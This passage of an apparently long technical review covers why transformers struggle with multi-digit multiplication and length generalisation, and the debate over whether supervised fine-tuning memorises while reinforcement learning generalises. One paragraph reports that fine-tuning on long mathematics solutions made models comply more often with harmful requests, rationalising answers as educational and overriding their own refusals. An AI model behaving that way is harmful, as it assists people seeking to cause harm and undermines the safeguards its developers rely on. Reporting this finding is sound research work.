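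The other assumption is that recovery is rare. That is reasonable for a model that never checks its work, since it can recover only by luck, but a model that does check can do better. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into noticing that a solution is wrong, finding the first wrong step and producing a corrected solution. Suppose a model succeeds at each of these half the time, so that it repairs one error in eight. If it made errors in 1% of steps and had that chance of repairing them at every later step, the limit on accuracy would level off at about 93% instead of falling towards zero. That figure is too high for real models, because they do not check after every step and a check can also spoil correct work.

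Evidence on how well models correct themselves is mixed. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that has the model reconsider any step with a confidence score below 0.5. Reconsidering these steps improved results overall, though earlier studies found that models often struggle to correct themselves without outside information.

The 2026 multiplication scores show that the old assumptions can be badly wrong. Four models got all 20 of Mohsenvand's 20-digit products right with reasoning switched on. By the schoolbook method, those 20 products take 8,000 one-digit multiplications, not counting the additions. A model that used this method and never corrected an error would need an error rate below about one in 11,500 to have a 50% chance of a perfect score. Either these models make errors extremely rarely or they correct them, and we can't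 tell which from the final scores.

### Methods that training does not find

The argument about slips applies only if a model can carry out each step. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers that never learned to do so. They trained two-layer networks from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, about 0.1% of all such products.

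Bai and colleagues trained one network on only problems and answers, which they call standard fine-tuning, although the network had no pretraining. It got less than 1% of new products right, and a 12-layer network did no better. They trained another network with written working at first, then removed eight tokens of it from the left after each pass through the data. By the end, this network had to give the answer with no working, and it got all 1,000 test products right.

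For 12 × 34, the working consists of 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, and the total so far, 408. A network that writes the answer directly needs a different running sum, one for each column. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, so that $a_0=2$, $a_1=1$, $b_0=4$ and $b_1=3$. Column $k$ collects every product $a_ib_j$ whose positions add up to $k$, plus the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before:

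$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+r_{k-1}$$

The last digit of $\hat c_k$ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry.

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits give 408 when read from the bottom up. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, column 3 contains four digit products, and the carry into that column depends on six more.

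The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. Those four became the only remaining source of loss, but the loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a state that small changes to the parameters do not improve.

A likely reason is that computing only part of a middle digit's calculation barely reduces the loss. If a network computes three of the four products in a column but not the last, the final digit of the sum is still nearly unpredictable.

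The team examined both networks to check that the failed one had not learned the link between distant digits. They changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failed network, some factor digits that should have influenced the middle of the answer did not. In the successful one they did, and a linear formula could predict the running sum from its internal values much more accurately than from the failed network's. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer fetched the ones it needed.

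If that diagnosis is right, training a network to track the running sum should cure it. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two parts of the second layer, known as attention heads, and added an auxiliary loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{LM}}+\lambda\cdot\frac12\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac18\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h-\hat c_k\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on the answer, $z_k^h$ is the estimate of the running sum from head $h$ at digit $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. A squared error shrinks as the estimate gets closer, unlike the loss on a digit, so partial progress lowers the loss. The two-layer network reached 99% without any written working. But the researchers had to know which intermediate value to supply, and that value is specific to multiplication.

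The network failed to fit even its training distribution, getting only about 1% of its own training problems right after 60 passes through them. The GPT2-XL that Dziri and colleagues trained from scratch had the same problem, but GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the sizes it had seen. Bai and colleagues tested their cures only on new four-by-four products, so their results don't show whether the cures work on longer numbers. Not every transformer fails this way. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a two-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, reached 95%.

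### Methods that suit a transformer

GPT-3 had some method that worked only on problems up to a certain size. Whether a learned method works on longer inputs seems to depend on how naturally a transformer can express it. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a testable conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat an operation once per digit while producing a single token. In each layer, all positions gather information from earlier positions at the same time. RASP, a programming language from 2021, contains only operations of this kind. Zhou and colleagues restricted it to operations they expected transformers to learn, and called the result RASP-L. RASP-L programs can compare two positions or move from one to the next, but they cannot calculate with positions, for instance to find the middle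 of the input.

The conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must solve it too, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

In a simple counting task, a network given 2 and 5 must write 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can do this by copying the starting number, then adding one to the last number written until it reaches the end point. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. Networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all, presumably because stopping after a fixed number of steps fitted the data as well as stopping at the end point.

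Ordinary addition does not meet the conditions. A network that writes the answer to 54 + 37 from left to right needs the carry from 4 + 7 before it can write the 9 in 91. It also has to calculate the digits' positions to find which ones to add together. Zhou and colleagues removed both obstacles by labelling each digit, as in "a5b4 + a3b7", and having the network write the answer from right to left, as "b1a9". Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible chains of carries, as in 381 + 619.

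Networks given labels but trained to write the answer in the usual left-to-right order failed on long chains of carries, which random pairs of numbers rarely produce. When the team resampled the training data so that chains of every length were equally common, the networks generalised to long chains too. Dziri and colleagues had suggested that transformers solve such tasks only by matching familiar patterns. These results count against that suggestion as a general claim.

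The conjecture relies on RASP-L, which was never fully defined. A short program for a task may also exist even if nobody has found one. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with a precisely defined language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program counts the positions so far that meet certain conditions and compares the counts. To check that brackets balance, for example, it verifies that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end.

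Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program, once the maximum input length is large enough. The learner picks nearly the simplest network that perfectly fits every input up to half that length, and this network is then correct up to the full length. They also proved that some tasks have no C-RASP program.

The two theories agree with experiments on small networks trained from scratch:

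| Task | Example | Suitable program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2, 5 → 2, 3, 4, 5 | RASP-L | Near-perfect at twice the trained length |
| Sorting | 4, 12, 3, 7 → 3, 4, 7, 12 | RASP-L | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copying without repeats | acdb → acdb | Both | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copying with repeats | abaa → abaa | Neither | Failure |
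| Majority | More a's than b's? | C-RASP | Success up to length 150 after training up to 50 |
| Parity | Even number of a's? | Neither | Chance level five tokens beyond training |
| Addition, ordinary format | 54 + 37 → 91 | Neither | Chance level five tokens beyond training |

A small change, such as allowing repeated symbols, can make a string harder to copy. If no symbol repeats, the network can search the original string for the last symbol it wrote and write the one after it. If symbols repeat, that search may find several matches, so the network has to keep track of its position.

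Huang and colleagues also tested 17 simple pattern languages. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. The networks generalised on the 13 but failed on the four. However, they chose each network's settings partly by its performance at up to twice the training length, so the tests at three times that length were not fully independent. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, had done well on all these languages in earlier work, so the difficulty depends on how well the architecture suits the task.

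### How long the training examples must be

Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies once the training inputs are long enough, but it does not specify a length. Experience suggests that this threshold can be sharp. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which models with up to three billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. After training on 30-digit numbers, models could add 60-digit ones.

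Yang and colleagues proved that no general method can calculate the threshold for C-RASP, even for programs with only two layers of counting. Their proof turns any equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the equation. If the smallest solution is enormous, the program rejects every short string, just like a program that rejects everything. Calculating how long the training strings must be to tell the two programs apart would require knowing whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians have proved that no procedure can decide this for all equations.

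The result is better for transformers that compute with fixed precision, as real hardware does. For these, strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are always enough, and in the worst case necessary.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the simpler fragments of C-RASP it studies, the number of examples needed for length generalization is at most exponential in the size of the program. Tasks that look alike can therefore have different bounds. Checking whether a string has more than $k$ a's takes one comparison, and the program grows only with the number of digits in $k$. Checking whether it has an even number of a's, up to $2k$, means checking for 0, 2, 4 and so on. This program grows in proportion to $k$, so the number of examples may grow exponentially with $k$.

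The experiments by Zetzsche and colleagues fit the theory. On strings two to three times longer than the training ones, networks scored at least 93.8% on the counting task for every $k$ up to 64. On the parity task, accuracy fell from 93.1% at $k=4$ to 84.2% at $k=8$ and 74.2% at $k=64$. Because of how they balanced the examples, a network that checked only the upper limit and ignored evenness would have scored at least 75%. The score at $k=64$ is therefore no sign that the network had learned parity for longer strings, although they describe the parity scores as well above chance. The theory permits this failure but doesn't require it, because the exponential figure is only an upper bound.

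For anyone assembling a large dataset, the most practical result concerns the choice between more examples and longer ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bound the error on long strings by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N\,a_C(K)}$$

where $N$ is the number of training strings and $K$ their maximum length. $C$ is a length that depends on the networks involved, below which two different rules may look identical. With an alphabet of $s$ letters, $a_C(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries that each succeed with probability $1/s$. It stands for the share of training strings long and varied enough to be informative.

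Suppose there are two letters and $C$ is 10. With strings of up to 10 letters, $a_C(K)$ is 1 in 1,024. With strings of up to 20 letters, it is about 0.59, so doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Doubling the length again cuts the remaining number by less than half. Experiments on strings five times longer than the training strings supported the prediction that extra length can help more than extra examples.

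The theory covers random strings, an idealised learner and tasks much simpler than multiplication. Still, it suggests that replacing some of the 1.8 million small problems with larger ones may work better for the same training budget.

### Written steps on longer problems

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but writing out its working lets it do a little more computation with each token. This makes parity learnable. Zhou and colleagues had networks write the running parity after each 1, with labels for the positions, and most of those trained on lengths above 35 then solved inputs of length 50. But each written step must itself suit a transformer. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, a scratchpad that looked natural to people made generalisation worse.

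*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with standard ways of marking position and a fixed set of symbols, C-RASP chains of thought can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Multiplication is one of these problems, so the theorem does not rule it out, but the chain of thought needs a suitable format.

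They identify two operations that break down on longer inputs: finding a particular place in the text and finding the latest of several recorded values. For the first, they give each position its own label, called a "signpost". For the second, they record changes instead of values, so the network only has to count. For example, if the working contains three changes of a cell from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell must now hold 1. They prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, a transformer can in principle learn to imitate any computer program at any length.

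Networks with 25 million parameters, trained on lengths up to 30, could solve parity problems twice that long when they recorded changes, but failed with an ordinary chain of thought. Signposts helped a network track the order of five objects through sequences 1.7 times as long as any in training. The team reported the best three training runs for each format, chosen partly by their results on longer problems, so these results show what a format can achieve more than what it usually achieves. GPT-3's scratchpads used ordinary digits, many of which recur, which may partly explain why they did not help with larger multiplication problems.

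### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, went further by changing both the layout of the problem and the architecture. Wei trained a network with only 321 parameters on binary numbers of two to six bits. The network correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers at lengths of up to 4,096 bits (about 1,233 decimal digits) each.

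The network is a cellular automaton, which repeatedly updates every cell of a grid using only that cell and its immediate neighbours. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ starts with the product $a_ib_j$ of two bits. At each update, values outside the first column move one place diagonally towards it. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder of its value after division by two, passes the carry to the next row and receives any value arriving diagonally.

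In binary, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11, so all four products of bits are 1. The first column starts as 1, 1, 0, 0, with the lowest bit first. After one update it is 1, 2, 1, 0, which are the same column sums needed for Bai and colleagues' running sum. Carrying the 2 gives 1, 0, 2, 0, and carrying again gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9.

With this layout, the individual steps don't get harder as problems get longer. A cell in the first column never holds more than 3, because it keeps at most 1, receives a carry of at most 1 and gets at most 1 from the diagonal. The same few local cases therefore recur at every length, and short problems can include all of them. In ordinary long multiplication, by contrast, the column sums grow with the length of the numbers.

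Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, including three transformers and a newer sequence model called Mamba. Wei reports that all five reached 100% accuracy on single updates in training, but that accuracy fell to zero when they had to apply their updates repeatedly at sizes larger than those in training. One of the five processes each cell separately, so it is hard to see how it could have learned a rule that moves values between cells. Wei's explanation for the transformers is that attention spreads over all the cells, so a pattern learned on small grids is disturbed on larger ones. If so, the transformers may have failed because the grid was larger rather than because they had to repeat the update. Measuring single-update accuracy on large grids would distinguish these two explanations.

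The automaton also had a lot of help. The grid already contains every product of two bits, so the network never has to multiply, and the layout puts values that belong together on the same diagonal. Each cell also has a signal showing whether its value is odd or even, which is most of what a carry requires. Wei trained the network on random intermediate states paired with the correct next state, so it never had to learn a method from problems and answers. The architecture forces it to use the same rule everywhere, and rounding after every update removes small numerical errors before they add up.

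Wei concludes that the long-range links that make multiplication hard for transformers come from the usual layout, a single line of digits, rather than from multiplication itself. The experiment supports this, at least for binary numbers, but it does not show that a network could discover the better layout. Mohsenvand's model got similar help from the program around it. A language model fine-tuned on lines of digits has to learn both which digits belong together and what to do with them.

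## Whether demonstrations memorise and rewards generalise

Nearly all the models described so far learned by reproducing prepared answers or worked solutions. Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards instead reinforces a model's own successful attempts. A model trained this way might be less likely to memorise particular solutions and more likely to find a method that also works on new problems.

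*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. Its title became a slogan, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 dispute the claim. The dispute matters to anyone with a large dataset of worked examples, because it is about whether failures to generalise come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) itself or from the data and schedules that researchers happened to use.

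### Card games and street navigation

Chu and colleagues used a card game called GeneralPoints and a navigation task called V-IRL. In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and has to combine their values into an equation that equals 24, using each card once. For 5, 4, 10 and 7, one solution is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The test was fair because the prompt gave the new values.

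In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real city streets. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and the OOD test required relative ones, such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and an image version. The image versions were also tested with the same rules but different visuals. In the card task, the model trained on black cards and was tested on red ones, and in the navigation task it trained on routes in New York and was tested in other cities.

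The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT. From that shared checkpoint they continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The OOD scores, in per cent, were:

| OOD test | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
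| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL raised every score and SFT lowered every score, so by the definition of transfer used here, RL transferred and SFT did harm. RL's gains varied a lot, though. With new card values, the RL model still failed on about 85% of problems. The scores for new cities correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes out of 18, so the largest gain in the table may be based on very few routes.

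The gain in the card game also depended on letting the model revise its equation after a checker reported what was wrong with it. RL raised OOD accuracy by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one.

When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the original model without SFT first, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer. RL also failed to restore OOD accuracy when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. The title therefore contrasts SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

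The card test changes two things at once. The model has to follow the new instructions, and it has to calculate with 11, 12 and 13, although no card was worth more than 10 in training. A low score could come from failing at either.

### Mathematics training and other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* carried the comparison over to ordinary benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. For SFT they used correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and for RL they used only the final answers. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

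| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) greatly improved planning but worsened programming, instruction following and conversation. Reinforcement learning (RL) improved all six areas tested. Among more than 20 publicly available models, those trained with RL also kept or improved their other skills more often than those trained with SFT, although the models also differ in size, data and architecture.

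The researchers found that, on the same text, SFT had moved the model's next-token probabilities much further from the base model's than RL had. RL had mostly changed the probabilities of connecting words such as "but" and "so", whereas SFT had changed those of many words unrelated to the task. This makes sense, because RL trains a model on text that the model itself produced, while SFT trains it to imitate another writer's style.

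These results concern whether a model keeps its existing skills and improves in other domains. A model can lose the ability to follow formatting instructions without having memorised the algebra problems it was trained on, because following those instructions does not use the rules of algebra. On new mathematics problems, the two methods were only three or four points apart.

### Fixed prompts

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that Chu and colleagues' SFT models could still play the game but ignored the changed instructions. If every training prompt includes the instruction that the jack counts as 10, that instruction never helps to predict the answer, so training does nothing to make the model use it.

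To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 of the 800,000 demonstrations in Chu and colleagues' card dataset. They also used 3,981 moves from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. At first the demonstrations gave only answers, without working. On Sokoban, the Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves, for instance by using 1 for "up".

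Lin and colleagues then built a "fake environment", where the prompt specified the new names but the checker accepted only the old ones. The same model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could evidently solve the puzzles and was answering in the old vocabulary. Llama behaved the same way in the card game, scoring 71% with the trained values, 0% when face cards counted as 5, and 68% when the prompt specified that change but the checker kept the old values. Qwen did not fit the pattern in the card game, scoring 23% with the new value and 1% in the fake environment.

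The remedy was to vary the instructions during training. In Sokoban, each example used four random words as the names of the moves. In the card game, the face cards took different values, such as 7, 8 and 9. Qwen's success rate on Sokoban with renamed moves rose from zero to between 84% and 92%.

In a separate change, the team replaced the bare answers with chains of thought. Qwen's scores in the card game, in per cent, show what each change contributed:

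| Training | Trained card values | Face cards all 5 | Jack 11, queen 12, king 13 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61 | 23 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Chains of thought | 95 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 26 |
| Chains of thought, varied prompts | 96 | 93 | 89 | 84 | 29 |
| RL after a little SFT | 93 | 80 | 80 | 69 | 22 |

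Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures in the 2025 study. Their figures support this only for instructions that keep the numbers within the trained range. On the values that Chu and colleagues tested, varied prompts raised Qwen's score from 6% to 7%. The larger obstacle was arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and written working overcame it.

Chains of thought also helped on harder Sokoban puzzles. Qwen was trained on puzzles with one box on a 6 × 6 grid, then tested on puzzles with two boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. It solved 19% after training on answers only and 40% after training on chains of thought and varied prompts. RL did better than this combination on only one of the harder tests, the five-card game, where Llama scored 37% after RL and 23% after SFT.

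The team generated the chains of thought by training a Qwen3-8B model with RL on the same task, sampling 16 responses per problem and keeping the correct ones. The experiment therefore shows that training on demonstrations can teach a model a method that works beyond the training range, but RL helped produce those demonstrations. The RL comparison was also weak in places. Llama solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the trained kind after RL, compared with 99% after SFT, so its low scores on harder puzzles after RL may reflect a poor training run. For every method, the team also chose the checkpoint to report by its average score across tests that included the OOD ones.

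### OOD skill lost during SFT and restored by RL

Testing a model only at the end of training can miss a better checkpoint from earlier. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked OOD accuracy throughout training on Chu and colleagues' two tasks and a third about matrices. In the card game, Llama-3.2-11B reached its highest OOD accuracy at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and a Qwen2.5 model at checkpoint 120 of 800. Accuracy with the new card values then declined.

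Llama had learned the answer format by about checkpoint 50, so the improvement from there to checkpoint 140 probably came from better arithmetic. During the later decline, which Jin and colleagues call "OOD forgetting", loss on in-distribution test problems kept falling and accuracy kept rising, so the usual checks for overfitting would not have detected a problem.

They then started RL from many different SFT checkpoints. RL restored OOD accuracy if it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but never raised it above its peak during SFT. At those checkpoints, the SFT model solved about 40% to 80% of problems of the kind it was trained on. RL trains a model by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so it works poorly when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed.

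One likely reason for the decline is that most hands have several correct equations. If the demonstration is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4, the SFT loss lowers the probability of the equally correct 4 + (7 − 5) × 10, whereas a checker rewards both.

Jin and colleagues also studied how the parameters changed, using singular value decomposition to break each parameter matrix into a set of directions and the strength of each direction. The strengths hardly changed during SFT or RL, while the loss and recovery of OOD accuracy coincided with rotations of the directions.

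These results weaken the idea that RL produces a general method that SFT cannot. On the same rule and with the same kind of demonstrations, an early SFT checkpoint outperformed the final RL model. But finding that checkpoint requires an OOD test during training, and RL recovered much of the lost accuracy without one. Jin and colleagues compare RL to techniques that prevent overfitting automatically.

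### Short training, poor solutions and weak base models

With long chains of thought, performance outside the training subject can follow the opposite course, falling first and then recovering. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B. They passed through the data eight times, for 640 training steps in total. The scores, in per cent, are averages over three runs:

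| Training steps | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | IFEval | Average length of MMLU-Pro responses, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 900 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 27,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 42.0 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 6,500 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 54.5 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 4,100 |

A researcher who stopped after one pass would conclude that SFT had damaged instruction following. Ren and colleagues think that short training explains part of the earlier result on mathematics and other subjects. The response lengths suggest that the dip occurs because, by step 20, the model had learned to write at length but not to reach a conclusion. Responses averaged 27,300 tokens and were capped at 32,768, so many probably ran out of room.

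Some scores did not fully recover. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base improved from 7.8% to 43.8% on programming, but its IFEval score started at 55.2% and ended at 42.3%. Training can also go on too long. Even the mathematics scores fell after 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

The experiment most relevant to choosing a dataset's size compared repetition with variety. Both runs trained for 640 steps of 32 examples, one making eight passes through 2,500 problems and the other a single pass through 20,000. The run with repetition scored higher on AIME24 (61.7% against 48.0%) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (59.9% against 46.8%). Eight passes through all 20,000 problems raised the AIME24 score to 66.0%, so more problems still helped, provided the model saw each solution several times, although this run used eight times as many examples per step.

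Short training cannot explain the failure of GPT-3 on larger products, because Dziri and colleagues passed through their data dozens of times.

The quality of the solutions mattered too. Ren and colleagues substituted short human-written solutions to the same problems, some with missing steps. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores fell from 37.5% to 20.4% on programming and from 77.8% to 74.8% on MATH500. When they used only the final write-up from each Qwen3-32B response, without the long chain of thought, the scores rose slightly, to 40.3% and 82.4%. A study that used the human-written set could easily conclude that SFT does not generalise at all.

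A large set of correct solutions can still be poor training data. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected about 500,000 mathematics problems with two correct solutions to each, one by DeepSeek-R1 and one by gpt-oss-120b. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.5% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss-120b solutions, even though its training loss settled lower on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, at 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6.

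The DeepSeek solutions often started a new idea without following the previous one through, and the fine-tuned models learned to do the same. Tripling the number of training steps did not close the gap. Removing the solutions that branched most often raised the average by up to 3.6 points, which supports this explanation, but the gain is small next to the 21-point difference for Llama.

The base model also limits generalisation. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same data. The 14-billion-parameter model improved on most benchmarks, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on all of them and kept writing very long responses.

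Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 problems from the number game Countdown, with long solutions full of trial and error. Its score rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH500, from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME24, and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming. They attribute these gains to learning general procedures, such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500 after training on the same data. Qwen3 may instead have already acquired these habits in pretraining, and the fine-tuning made it use them more often.

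The same training made the models less safe. After SFT on long mathematics solutions, three models complied more often with harmful requests from a test set called HEx-PHI. The increase was much smaller when the chains of thought were left out of the training data. According to a phrase detector, the 14-billion-parameter model justified answering, for example by calling the request educational, in 6.3% of its responses before training, 67.3% after training, and 31.0% after training without chains of thought. The persistence that may help a model solve a hard integral here helped it overcome its own refusals.

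Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the results on general abilities were mixed. But the SFT model had the advantage of training on a larger model's solutions, and the two runs used different amounts of computation. Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is generally better.

### Unequal amounts of data

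Giving SFT and RL the same problems does not give them the same amount of data, because RL usually makes several attempts at each problem. A widely used RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. It then scores attempt $i$ against the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

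Training makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. With a reward of 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, if two of eight attempts are right, those two score about 1.73 each and the other six about −0.58 each. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

GRPO therefore learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty, without anyone selecting them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that this explains part of RL's advantage in models that process images and text, and proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap. The survey by Yu and colleagues lists other SFT methods that drop problems too hard for the model.

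Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much the number of solutions per problem matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, an RL method, using eight attempts per problem. The model's average score on twelve general reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics rose from 33.8 to 43.8. They then trained the same base model with SFT on one correct solution per problem, taken either from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained model. Both SFT models roughly matched the RL-trained model in mathematics but did worse on the general benchmarks.

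The format of the answers may explain part of that gap. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on them, well below what random guessing would give.

Hou and colleagues next matched the SFT data to different counts from the RL run:

| What the SFT data matched | Number of solutions | General reasoning after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | About 15,000 | Clearly below RL |
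| Problems that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better than with 15,000 |
| Correct attempts | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| All attempts, right and wrong | About 138,000 | Similar to RL |

The set of 10,000 did better than the set of 15,000, which fits the idea that training on problems too hard for a model does harm. The largest set included about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers. Earlier experiments with wrong chains of thought found that such solutions often contain sound steps. Still, the match with RL is only numerical, since GRPO makes wrong attempts less likely while SFT trains the model to reproduce them.

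Mixing the two sources helped further. SFT on 138,000 solutions, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, beat RL on the general benchmarks. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture only about matched RL (42.6 versus 42.5), and SFT on solutions from Qwen3-14B alone scored 39.7. As in the Sokoban and card experiments, the strongest SFT results used data from a model already trained with RL.

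### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think that larger sets help because they contain more of the rare ways of solving a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138, a few very common and most rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. Sets with eight solutions per problem covered more of the rarest methods than sets with one. Models trained on the larger sets also used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and answered more questions correctly with them.

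The link is plausible, but the count does not establish it. With a fixed threshold of 100, a set eight times as large will cover more methods even if the mixture is the same. The larger set also contains more of everything else, including ordinary solutions. An experiment could isolate the effect by replacing the rare methods in a large set with common ones.

Hou and colleagues also proved a result about a much simplified one-layer network trained for a single step. Each question has $K$ correct answers, which stand for different methods, and a different clue in the text points to each one. In the out-of-distribution test, the text contains only one of the clues. RL learns all the answers equally and passes for every clue. SFT passes for a clue if its answer made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to that question, and succeeds at most half the time if that share was below $1/K$.

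For $K=100$, those limits are about 22% and 1%. At most four methods can each have a 22% share, so the guarantee for SFT covers very few of them. The limits apply to a method's share of the data, and collecting more solutions from the same models does not tend to raise that share. The theorem is therefore a better argument for increasing the variety of solutions than for increasing their number.

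### The same rule or another subject

The studies in this dispute use the word "generalisation" for different tests:

| Study | Training task | OOD test | Same rule as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Card game, navigation | New card values, directions, colours and cities | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | Card game, Sokoban | New names and values, larger puzzles, more cards | Yes |
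| Jin and colleagues | Card game, navigation, matrices | Changed versions of each task | Yes, at least in the card game and navigation |
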